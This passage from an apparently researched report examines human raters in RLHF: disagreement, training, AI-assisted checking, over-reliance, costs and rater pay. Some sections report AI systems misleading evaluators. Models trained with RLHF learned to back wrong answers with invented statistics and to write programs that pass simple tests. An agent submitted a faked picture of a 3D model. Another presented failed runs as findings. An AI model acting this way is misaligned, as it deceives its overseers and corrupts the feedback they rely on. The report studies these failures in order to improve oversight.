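| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
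| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition had no noticeable effect, and people who received it seem to have followed their own opinions. The detailed guidelines made people agree, but the experiment did not test whether anyone's opinion about hate speech changed.

Suppose six of 20 people find a post hateful, but the guideline classes it as acceptable. If all 20 learn the guideline and apply it, the dataset will show unanimous agreement. Training should produce this result in a prescriptive project, but it would defeat the purpose of a descriptive one, because nobody who uses the dataset later could discover that 30% found the post hateful. Hiring only people who agree with the researchers has a similar effect, because it excludes the objectors before they label anything.

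A descriptive project can still train its raters to use the software, understand slang and read both answers to the end. It should not teach them which answer to prefer, or judge them by how often they agree with others.

Röttger and colleagues warn that projects that don't choose between the two aims end up with data that serve neither. This can easily happen in RLHF. Anthropic's 2022 project let raters use their own ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness, but a standard reward model reduces such choices to one score per answer. Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a spread of scores instead. It was better than standard models at identifying answers that people would disagree about. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their principles before they start rating, so that a developer can see which approach each score reflects.

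### Who decides what raters learn?

A developer who wants one standard could train raters to follow a written list of principles, but principles conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. An accurate answer might mention frightening illnesses, a reassuring one might leave them out, and a cautious one might only recommend seeing a doctor. Someone has to decide whether accuracy, reassurance or referral matters most.

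Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict by applying 21 of them, such as avoiding racism and being helpful, to two public datasets of human comparisons. They had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured, and the principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, the raters' choices usually favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over protecting free speech or being helpful, so the raters in effect decided which principles took priority.

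Even when the principles that applied all favoured the same answer, raters chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the raters had never seen the list of principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. Some raters may also have had a good reason not on the list.

More detailed principles would give raters less freedom but would not remove the need for judgement. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that people can instead exercise that judgement when they write the rater instructions, set the rule for breaking ties or choose how to combine votes. Those people decide what the principles mean in practice. At OpenAI in 2020 and 2022, they were largely the researchers, and for AlpacaFarm they were five student authors.

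Being good at rating doesn't give these people authority over every question. A mathematician can settle whether a proof is correct, and users are usually the best judges of how long they want an answer to be. The psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries is harder to settle because it concerns how much risk to accept on behalf of vulnerable people. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, carers and community health workers may have different standards from psychiatrists, and that relying on clinicians alone lets one profession define the right answer. Including the others would probably increase disagreement, so someone would still have to make the final decision.

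Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to weigh principles against each other. Courts can review a judge's decision because the judge has to give reasons, but a preference label records only the choice. A developer could make labels easier to review by publishing its guidelines, recording the reasons for decisions on disputed cases, and having a separate, untrained group label some of the same items. Comparing that group's labels with the trained raters' labels would show which opinions the official standard had overruled and how many people held them.

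## Can training help when the work is too hard for the rater to check?

Sometimes a rater knows what the developer wants but still can't tell which answer is better, even though one is. Training can make raters check more carefully, and fact-checkers in one project became clearly more accurate with practice. But a short course can't give raters specialist knowledge, and it may not protect them from a model that has learned to make wrong answers look right.

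Developers have therefore also tried to make the task easier by dividing it into parts, showing raters an AI's criticism of the work, and having a model rate some items. The gains so far are modest because raters often accept an AI's advice when it is wrong, and because it is hard to predict when a person will do better than a model.

### Too little time, too little knowledge

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in answers from Google's Gemini models. They recruited raters for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. Each rater looked at one sentence, searched the web, and decided whether the sentence was accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, the raters matched the labels of a more trusted group 75.1% of the time. In a later round, raters from the same pool, now with more practice, matched the trusted group's labels 82.7% of the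 time.

That is a large gain, but it may not all be skill. Raters spent about 2.4 minutes on each rating in the first round and about 4.6 minutes in the last. Some raters also had AI material to read, which takes time, but the practised raters may have been more accurate partly because they worked more slowly. The people who kept coming back may also have been better raters from the start.

Practice does much less for a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge an answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions from existing tests to more than 420 people recruited online. The majority answer was right on 44% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 12.5% of a harder set. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 68% and 19% on them. On one test of spotting deception, which needs no specialist knowledge, people did about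 as well as the model (83% versus 82%).

A lesson in comparing answers could teach these people to notice when a question is beyond them and pass it on, or to look up what they don't know, though it would not have taught them graduate-level physics. The Skywork team's annotators produced more useful labels when they could use search engines and language models.

### Wrong answers that look right

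Raters who lack time or knowledge make errors whichever model wrote the answer. RLHF adds another difficulty by making a model more likely to produce whatever raters approve of, including mistakes they don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with two small models that are now several generations old.

One model answered questions about passages of nearly 4,000 words, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from preference comparisons by visitors to a public website.

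The other model wrote Python programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest of the official tests, of which there were 34 on average.

Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and weren't told whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

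| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. After RLHF, evaluators approved more than half of the wrong answers to the questions, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

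The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard. The errors had become harder to find. Before RLHF, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. Afterwards they were more consistent, and they supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the official tests, while the version from before RLHF passed 58% but usually failed the first test a student tried.

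Wen and colleagues describe the evaluators' training as practice with the software on warm-up examples, not instruction in spotting misleading arguments. They also did not compare evaluators of different ability. The results therefore show that capable people with ordinary preparation were fooled more often, but not how much they would have benefited from better preparation.

More time might have helped most with the questions. People working without a time limit had supplied the answer key, so the questions were within human ability. The evaluators had three minutes, but reading one passage at 250 words a minute takes about 15.

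It is clearer what training should teach for the programs, because the students' tests were too simple. A course could teach them to try large numbers and unusual inputs. But if the developer used their new judgements for another round of RLHF, the model would adapt to the new tests too. That is harmless if passing the tests nearly guarantees that a program is correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Teaching raters a thorough check could therefore improve the next model, but if they learn only a few warning signs, the model might just learn to avoid those.

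### Dividing the work into parts

If a rater can't judge a whole piece of work, a developer can ask about smaller pieces. OpenAI did this in a well-known 2021 project on summarizing books, which Xu and colleagues cite as an early success. A model summarized short sections, then summarized those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. A rater could judge the summary of a section by reading that section. But a detail in chapter 2 may matter only in chapter 20, and a rater who has read only chapter 2 can't know that.

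Xu and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-5-mini did the dividing:

1. The model split each question into several parts, answered them, and stated its confidence in each answer.
2. Raters saw all the parts. They answered those on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, and could change the others.
3. The model combined the answers into a final one.

The researchers used 191 questions on which the model had been least confident overall. Compared with people working without help, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, 18 on very hard academic questions, and 10 on factual questions that require a web search. Each gain comes from about 30 questions or fewer, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

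On three tests of detecting deception, accuracy did not change. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model divided the conversations by topic, although the task was to tell whether somebody was lying. Deception often shows only in how statements fit together, so raters who check each statement separately can miss it. Training raters to judge the parts better would not fix this, because the problem is how the model divided the task.

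Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found another problem with a similar method. They tested 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets, including AI agents' unsafe plans and models' deceptive behaviour. On the cultural knowledge dataset, the model filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in most sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work. Across all eight datasets, accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 64.5%.

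### Showing the rater a critique

A developer can also give raters the whole work along with a list of possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained models called CriticGPT to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code.

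The critics then found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as "flawless". Most of that data wasn't code, although the researchers had trained the critics on code. This is evidence that OpenAI's raters were missing faults in real training data, but the number of errors doesn't show what share of the data was wrong.

The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. When contractors worked with a critic, the pair caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms, which requires enough skill to check whether a reported bug is real. Training could help by teaching raters a simple check, such as running the code on an input that should trigger the bug. It would help less with critiques of legal arguments, which raters can't test this way.

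### Leaving some items to a model

Another approach uses human raters only where they are likely to do better than a model. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that produced that verdict. If it judged a sentence accurate in 30 of 50 attempts, its confidence was 60%.

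The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, and the human raters' majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The gain is small because people judged only 15% of the sentences. Improving accuracy by 10.8 points on 15% of them adds about 1.6 points overall. Even if training had made the raters perfect on those 280 sentences, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. The remaining errors would have been on sentences where the AI was confident but wrong, which were never shown to raters.

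Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% by showing raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because they opened this round to all previous participants. They also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is.

Later attempts to extend this to other tasks were mostly disappointing. Xu and colleagues reached 69.3%, barely above the 68.9% that GPT-5-mini reached alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

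Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement but no reliable way to achieve it. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3% of their items, and people were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for choosing in each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people or the model alone, whichever was better.

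Human raters' errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than two different models' errors did with each other (0.60). A rater who is less accurate than a model can therefore be a more useful second opinion than another model, as long as the developer can tell when to trust the rater.

Training might make raters' confidence scores more trustworthy, which would make their ratings easier to combine with a model's. In the Czech experiment on machine-written text, feedback after each answer made people better at judging when they were right.

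### Why help can make raters worse

Raters who accept wrong advice from an AI are over-relying on it. Jain and colleagues examined how over-reliance depends on what raters see. Nine groups each saw a different selection of the AI's work, and a tenth worked without help. The table shows how some of these forms of help, and those in the two later studies, changed people's accuracy.

| Help that raters received | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
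|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | +8.0 points | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Jain and colleagues: the same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | about +15 points | Significantly worse |
| Xu and colleagues: the AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (not significant) |
| Shi and colleagues: the AI's three likeliest answers, with explanations | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
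| Shi and colleagues: the task in parts, mostly filled in | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |

In Jain and colleagues' study, showing raters the AI's verdicts and reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall it brought no significant improvement. Quotations alone gave raters material to consider without suggesting a conclusion. The study also tested a short debate, with one AI argument for each verdict. The debate caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help either, possibly because there was so much text that raters ignored it.

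The raters in Xu and colleagues' study were no less accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because their accuracy was already low. They worked on the questions that the model found hardest, and without help they were right on only 28% of them.

Shi and colleagues' results are the most worrying, because their tasks were closest to real safety work. Raters judging AI agents' detailed plans recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the drop. The assistants had no access to search, which may explain why the three suggested answers lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points.

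Shi and colleagues showed the three answers in random order and hid the model's confidence, so raters weren't simply following the model's ranking. Yet when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong and one of the others was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a deception dataset and 16% on a dataset about values. Picking at random would have been right more often. The top-ranked answer probably came with a more convincing explanation.

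### Does training reduce over-reliance?

Jain and colleagues' software warned raters in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could mislead them and that its verdict could be wrong, but raters who saw the verdict with the reasoning still relied on it too much.

Practice at the task did not prevent it either. By the last round, raters had become more accurate on their own, and the quotations no longer helped. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did significantly worse than those who worked without help. Bad advice does more harm to better raters because they would more often have been right without it, and these raters had apparently not learned when to reject it. A developer who trains raters should therefore test the AI assistance again afterwards, because assistance that helped beginners may make experienced raters less accurate.

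Warnings and ordinary practice don't teach raters when a particular AI tends to be wrong. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams of people and AI did better after the people learned about each side's strengths and weaknesses. They also cite evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it, which a developer can require without any training.

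A developer could train raters directly with gold items on which the AI's advice is sometimes wrong, telling them after each item whether they should have accepted it. If the advice were wrong much more often in training than in real work, raters might learn to reject good advice, much as managers who learn about rating errors can overcorrect.

### Work that people still have to judge

Some very difficult work no longer needs a rater. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes an AI-made proof in mathematical physics whose written version runs 1,147 pages. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version. People still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant, but that is far less work than following the argument.

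Nothing similar exists for a research plan or an architect's drawing. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI agents' work on freelance projects with work by paid professionals. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out.

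Raters need to know how to inspect the work beyond its appearance. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model. The technology news site The Decoder reports that exposing the fake required opening the 3D file and examining its geometry, and that an AI judge has the same limits as the AI it is judging. It is easy to train raters to open the file, but teaching them to recognise bad geometry takes longer, so it may be simpler to hire someone who already can.

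In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). All of this work would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted it.

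One of the mistakes shows why raters need expertise to check such work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A rater who knew little about such experiments could have mistaken the failures for an interesting discovery.

For the November round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again tested six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's own index of capabilities. None of them met the employee standard. That standard comes from one organisation, and its staff may favour their own house style, but misreading an experiment is a substantive error.

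### Is there a ceiling that training can't lift?

These results support the view that trained experts remain the standard for judging open-ended work. Models are weakest where nobody can write down all the criteria in advance, which is also where a judge most needs experience. Jain and colleagues add that people will remain the authority on some questions however capable models become, because the only way to find out what people want in an entirely new situation is to ask them.

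The opposing view is that models are becoming too capable for people to evaluate without help. McAleese and colleagues describe RLHF as "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output". The fact-checking results fit this view. Even after practice, individual raters were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. If the supervisor is weak enough, preference training can fail altogether, as it did in Ye and colleagues' simulations.

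The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence concerns different people. The raters whom models outperformed were mostly online recruits with a few minutes for each item. The people at Epoch AI who found fault with the models had done the work themselves. Wen and colleagues' answer key shows that a question too hard to answer in three minutes can be manageable without a time limit. So a good part of the apparent limit on what raters can check comes from how much time they get, what tools they have and how they are recruited.

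For a rater who has all three, further training matters most near the point where they can only just follow the work, if Irving and Askell are right that such a threshold exists. That point keeps moving. For example, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

Jain and colleagues warn that as models improve, it will also become harder to find experts who can supply the right answers for gold items. Without these answers, a developer can still train raters and see their agreement rise, but cannot measure whether they have become more accurate.

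## What does accurate human rating cost at scale?

Training a rater usually costs less than hiring extra raters to outvote that person's mistakes, as long as the rater stays for a while and the guideline doesn't change. But many raters report unpaid training, tight time limits and unexplained scores, and some have let a chatbot do the rating for them. Developers can also have a model label most comparisons and pay people only for the rest, but then they have to decide which human labels are still worth buying.

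### When does training pay for itself?

Suppose each label costs $1 and untrained raters are right on 72% of comparisons. If three of them judge each comparison independently, the majority is right about 81% of the time, and the developer pays $3 per comparison. Now suppose $100 of training brings one rater up to 81%. Using that rater instead of the three saves the developer $2 per comparison, which recovers the $100 after 50 comparisons.

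That number doesn't depend on wages. If a label takes four minutes, $1 a label is $15 an hour, and $100 pays for six hours and 40 minutes of practice. A lawyer on ten times that wage would cost ten times as much to train, but each label saved would also be worth ten times as much. What matters is how long the training takes compared with a label. (The sum leaves out the trainer's time, which costs less per person in a large group.)

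Fifty is an optimistic figure, though, and modest changes can double it:

| Change to the example | Comparisons needed to repay the training |
|---|---|
| No change | 50 |
| Trained raters take 1.9 times as long over each label | 93 |
| Half of the trainees leave before rating anything | 100 |
| A trained label replaces two untrained ones, not three | 100 |
| A new guideline requires $50 of retraining | 25 more each time |

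The slower pace comes from the practised fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study. The fourth row applies to developers who buy one label per pair, as OpenAI usually did in 2020, and rely on the reward model to average out the mistakes. The number of labels they need is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the raters' accuracy margin above 50%. In the example, that margin is 31 percentage points for trained raters and 22 for untrained ones, so developers need about half as many labels from trained raters.

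At four minutes each, 100 comparisons take less than seven hours, so a short course is still worthwhile with fairly high turnover. Changes to the guideline can do more harm than turnover. If a new version reverses the right answer on 10% of comparisons, the accuracy of a trained rater who misses the change drops from 81% to about 75%, which loses two-thirds of the benefit of training. The developer may also have to replace old labels. Buying 10,000 labels again would cost as much as training 100 raters, so developers should run a pilot before training anyone.

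Adding raters doesn't fix errors they all share, but training can. Suppose untrained raters all choose the longer answer on the 20% of pairs where it looks better but is worse, and are right on 90% of the other pairs. Each rater is right 72% of the time. A majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and no number of raters could exceed 80%. If training corrects this error on half of those pairs, one trained rater is right 81% of the time. But a course that teaches a mistaken rule replaces scattered errors with one that every trained rater makes.

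### What raters earn

General raters in the United States earn little. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 data workers surveyed in 2025. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reported that the Google contractor GlobalLogic started general raters at $16 an hour. Its "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work.

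Advertised pay at the end of 2026 is much higher. On 5 December, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which collects openings from dozens of platforms, gave a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. The same job board's *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that different platforms advertise for experts:

| Field | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
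|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Platforms hire in different countries, which explains part of the gap. But even among law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, the medians ranged from $24 to $300. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that one company, Mercor, pays about 30,000 people by the hour, including doctors, lawyers and cooks.

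Advertised rates don't show what raters earn, because they leave out how many hours of work a person will get and how much of the time is unpaid. A list of openings may also contain a larger share of specialist jobs than the workforce as a whole. When a developer hires raters through agencies, advertised rates understate what the developer pays. At GlobalLogic, raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their share.

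Fixing disagreement by averaging is very expensive at expert rates. In the study of three psychiatrists, about 32 experts would have had to score each answer to give a highly reliable average for one of the qualities. If each expert charged $180 an hour and took five minutes per answer, scoring one answer would cost $480.

### Working conditions that undo training

The union survey also asked about training. Only 15% of respondents called theirs highly effective, while 36% called it not effective. Nearly half (46%) said that at least several times a week they got tasks for which they had not had adequate training. (The report's headline figure of 87% "regularly" seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never".)

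The organizers found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The sample included content moderators and search raters as well as people who judge AI answers. The survey didn't measure anyone's accuracy, but it shows several ways a sound training programme could fail once the work begins.

Raters may not be paid for training. Among survey respondents, 26% were not paid for training time, and the figure was 56% among independent contractors. A rater in Ohio said the employer suggested training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it. Raters who lose money by practising have a strong incentive to click through the material quickly.

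AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, describes a British student who worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he earned $11.25 an hour overall. Paying him for the training would have raised the cost of each label by a third, from $1 to $1.33 in the example above. That is still less than half the price of three labels from untrained raters, if the training works as well as assumed. Some of his training was for a project that never started, so that part could not have improved his labels.

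Time limits can undo training that teaches raters to work carefully. Of the respondents who had to meet an average time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. At $15 an hour, five minutes of work pays $1.25. A rater who takes ten minutes to do the task properly therefore earns $7.50 an hour, which creates a financial incentive to rush.

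Only 14% of respondents said the measures their employer judged them by were completely clear. Some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work, and one asked, "How can you improve if you don't know that?"

Raters may also lose the chance to discuss hard cases. According to Fraizer, managers at GlobalLogic in 2025 stopped content moderators from asking each other too many questions but still expected them to be 97% accurate. That target would make little sense for preference comparisons. The people who wrote OpenAI's standard agreed with each other only 73% of the time before discussion, so raters could reach 97% only by learning to predict the official answer.

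Employers lose their investment in training when they cut trained staff. GlobalLogic had 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May. Raters who stay don't always get to use the skills they've built. One at GlobalLogic had become good at checking a model's facts, tone and grammar when the company, without warning, switched her to different tasks each day. A fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of the unusable work. That is one person's guess, but it fits the evidence that unclear rules cause many errors that look like the rater's fault.

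### How do you reward care when no answer is certain?

A developer can't see how hard a rater is thinking, so an obvious remedy is to hide gold items in the work and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Liu and colleagues analyse such a contract in their paper on golden questions, with a basic wage and a bonus for passing. They point out that preference comparisons, unlike image labels, have no fixed right answer, since careful people can prefer different responses.

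The number of gold items a test needs therefore depends heavily on how much careful people agree on them. On a pair where 95% of careful people would choose A, a careful rater picks A 95% of the time and someone clicking at random picks it 50% of the time. With ten such pairs and a pass mark of eight, the careful rater misses the bonus about 1% of the time, and the random clicker wins it about 5% of the time. If careful people split 60 to 40 on each pair, an equally reliable test would need roughly 370 pairs.

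The gold items used to test raters need nearly certain answers. They must also look like ordinary items, or raters will spot them and save their effort for the test. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to pick suitable pairs from preference data and tried them on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The gold pairs were a better measure of how people were behaving than the usual survey check, which tells participants to click a particular option.

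But an item whose correct answer is nearly certain is usually easy. A rater who judges the easy pairs honestly and guesses on the hard ones will collect the bonus, although training should improve judgment on the hard pairs. And like badly chosen worked examples, a set of items in which the longer response usually wins can teach raters to prefer longer responses.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs* that checking raters against an expert runs into the same difficulty. If careful people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a careful rater and a careful expert will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more often than if the rater tossed a coin. They propose checking raters' consistency with their own answers instead, which has the same strengths and limitations as the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

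The paper also compares two ways to pay raters. An all-or-nothing bonus strongly motivates raters near the pass mark, but not those who are sure to pass or fail. Pay that rises with every successful check gives everyone some reason to take care. In the paper's model, the developer always loses something because it can't observe raters' effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts that loss to about a quarter when pay rises with each successful check, but only to a little under half with the bonus.

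This advantage depends on raters being able to adjust their effort in small steps. Earlier theoretical work by Frick and colleagues (2023) favoured the bonus when people choose among a few fixed levels of effort. Real raters may be somewhere in between, so a developer would do better to try both kinds of pay than to rely on either proof. Neither helps raters who are already trying but don't know what the guideline means.

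### Raters who let an AI decide

Rewards for speed also tempt raters to hand the work to a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor who admitted using AI said they had "just needed a little boost". Another said that people used it "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught.

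Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The evidence comes from a few anonymous workers and some internal documents, so it doesn't show what share of the labels is affected. One document mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors, so even if only a small share of them used language models, that would be a lot of people.

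When a rater copies a chatbot's verdict, the developer pays the price of a human label for an AI-generated one. If three raters copy the same chatbot, the developer pays $3 for one opinion, and a majority vote can't correct the chatbot's mistakes. The usual warning signs may also disappear, because the three raters will agree perfectly.

Copying can also distort the test a developer uses to check whether AI-generated labels are good enough. Suppose a model agrees with genuine raters on 75% of comparisons, but 30% of the "human" labels are secretly copied from that model. The measured agreement will be 82.5%, which overstates how closely the model matches human judgement.

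AI help can improve labels, as it did for Skywork-Reward-V2, but that team knew about the help and could measure its effect. When raters use AI without disclosing it, the developer doesn't know which labels came from a model or which model they used.

Raters who copy from AI are hard to catch. The internal rules tell reviewers not to rely on AI detectors, but to look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The first two signs can appear only when raters have to write something. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes another OpenAI project, in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, then rate and critique several answers. Those summaries and critiques can reveal copying. If raters only choose between two answers, reviewers can check only how long they took.

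The rules also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, since raters who know the signs of machine-made work can hide them. This is understandable, but it interferes with training, because a rater whose honest work shows those signs will not find out what to change.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. The contractor is probably right about the average effect. If raters are right 81% of the time and one in 100 reverses every choice, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points. Raters who copy the same chatbot are a bigger danger because their errors all go in the same direction.

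### Paying people for 6% of the labels

If some raters are already passing on a model's opinion, a developer might prefer to buy the model's labels directly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) compared feedback from a language model with feedback from people. AI-generated labels approximated human judgement to some extent, but their quality depends on the instructions, the difficulty of the task and the model's biases.

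Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for a compromise in which people label only the comparisons that a model probably got wrong. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) labels every pair, using written principles and a few examples.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and see how strongly it agrees with each one. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair with a correct label. Weak agreement or disagreement suggests a hard pair or a mistake.
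3. They reverse the labels with which the reward model disagrees most strongly, and send people a batch of the doubtful ones next to these.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, leaving out many doubtful ones. Each human label appears several times, so that the many AI labels don't drown it out.
5. They repeat the process for several rounds, and the last reward model then labels the whole dataset.

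The researchers tried this on Anthropic's 2022 assistant data and on the Reddit summaries, and counted a label as correct if it matched the human one. On the assistant data, GPT-4o was right 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6%. On the summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs, rather than selected ones, brought only a small improvement.

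The team then trained language models on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of the model before this training. The table shows how often the judge preferred the newly trained model:

| Labels used for training | Assistant replies | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's, plus 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
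| GPT-4o's, plus 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels alone did not improve the assistant. The targeted mixture scored two points higher than using human labels for everything, and Xu and colleagues think their method filtered out some of the noise in the human data. But the judge was also a language model and may have favoured a model trained largely on another model's labels, and a two-point lead is too small to rule that out.

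The method may work less well with a typical rater's labels, which seem much noisier than the ones in this test. No model can predict a rater's random mistakes, and the final reward model for the assistant data matched 91.8% of the human labels in the test, so at most about 8% of those labels can have been random mistakes. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only 63% of the time.

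### Which human labels are still worth buying?

The process needs people's answers on the doubtful pairs. When Xu and colleagues ran it without any human labels, accuracy on the assistant data stayed near 75% through five rounds, compared with almost 88% when people contributed. The model's own labels were not enough to teach it the raters' preferences.

Targeting also changes what a developer can afford. Labelling 100,000 pairs at $1 each costs $100,000. If people judge only 6,500 of them, the same money would pay about $15 a label, enough for five minutes of a $180-an-hour expert's time. (The AI labelling and the repeated training add to the bill.)

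The developer should probably spend some of the saving on making human labels more accurate, because each mistake now does more damage. People label only the hard pairs, on which raters err most. In several of the tests, the researchers also repeated each human label four times in the training data, so a wrong label would count four times. They treated all the human labels as correct, so they did not measure how much harm wrong ones would do.

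Gold items are worth buying because the developer uses them to judge every other label, human or AI. Human labels are also the only direct record of what different groups of people want, and a model's guess about their views can't replace that record when those views are in dispute.

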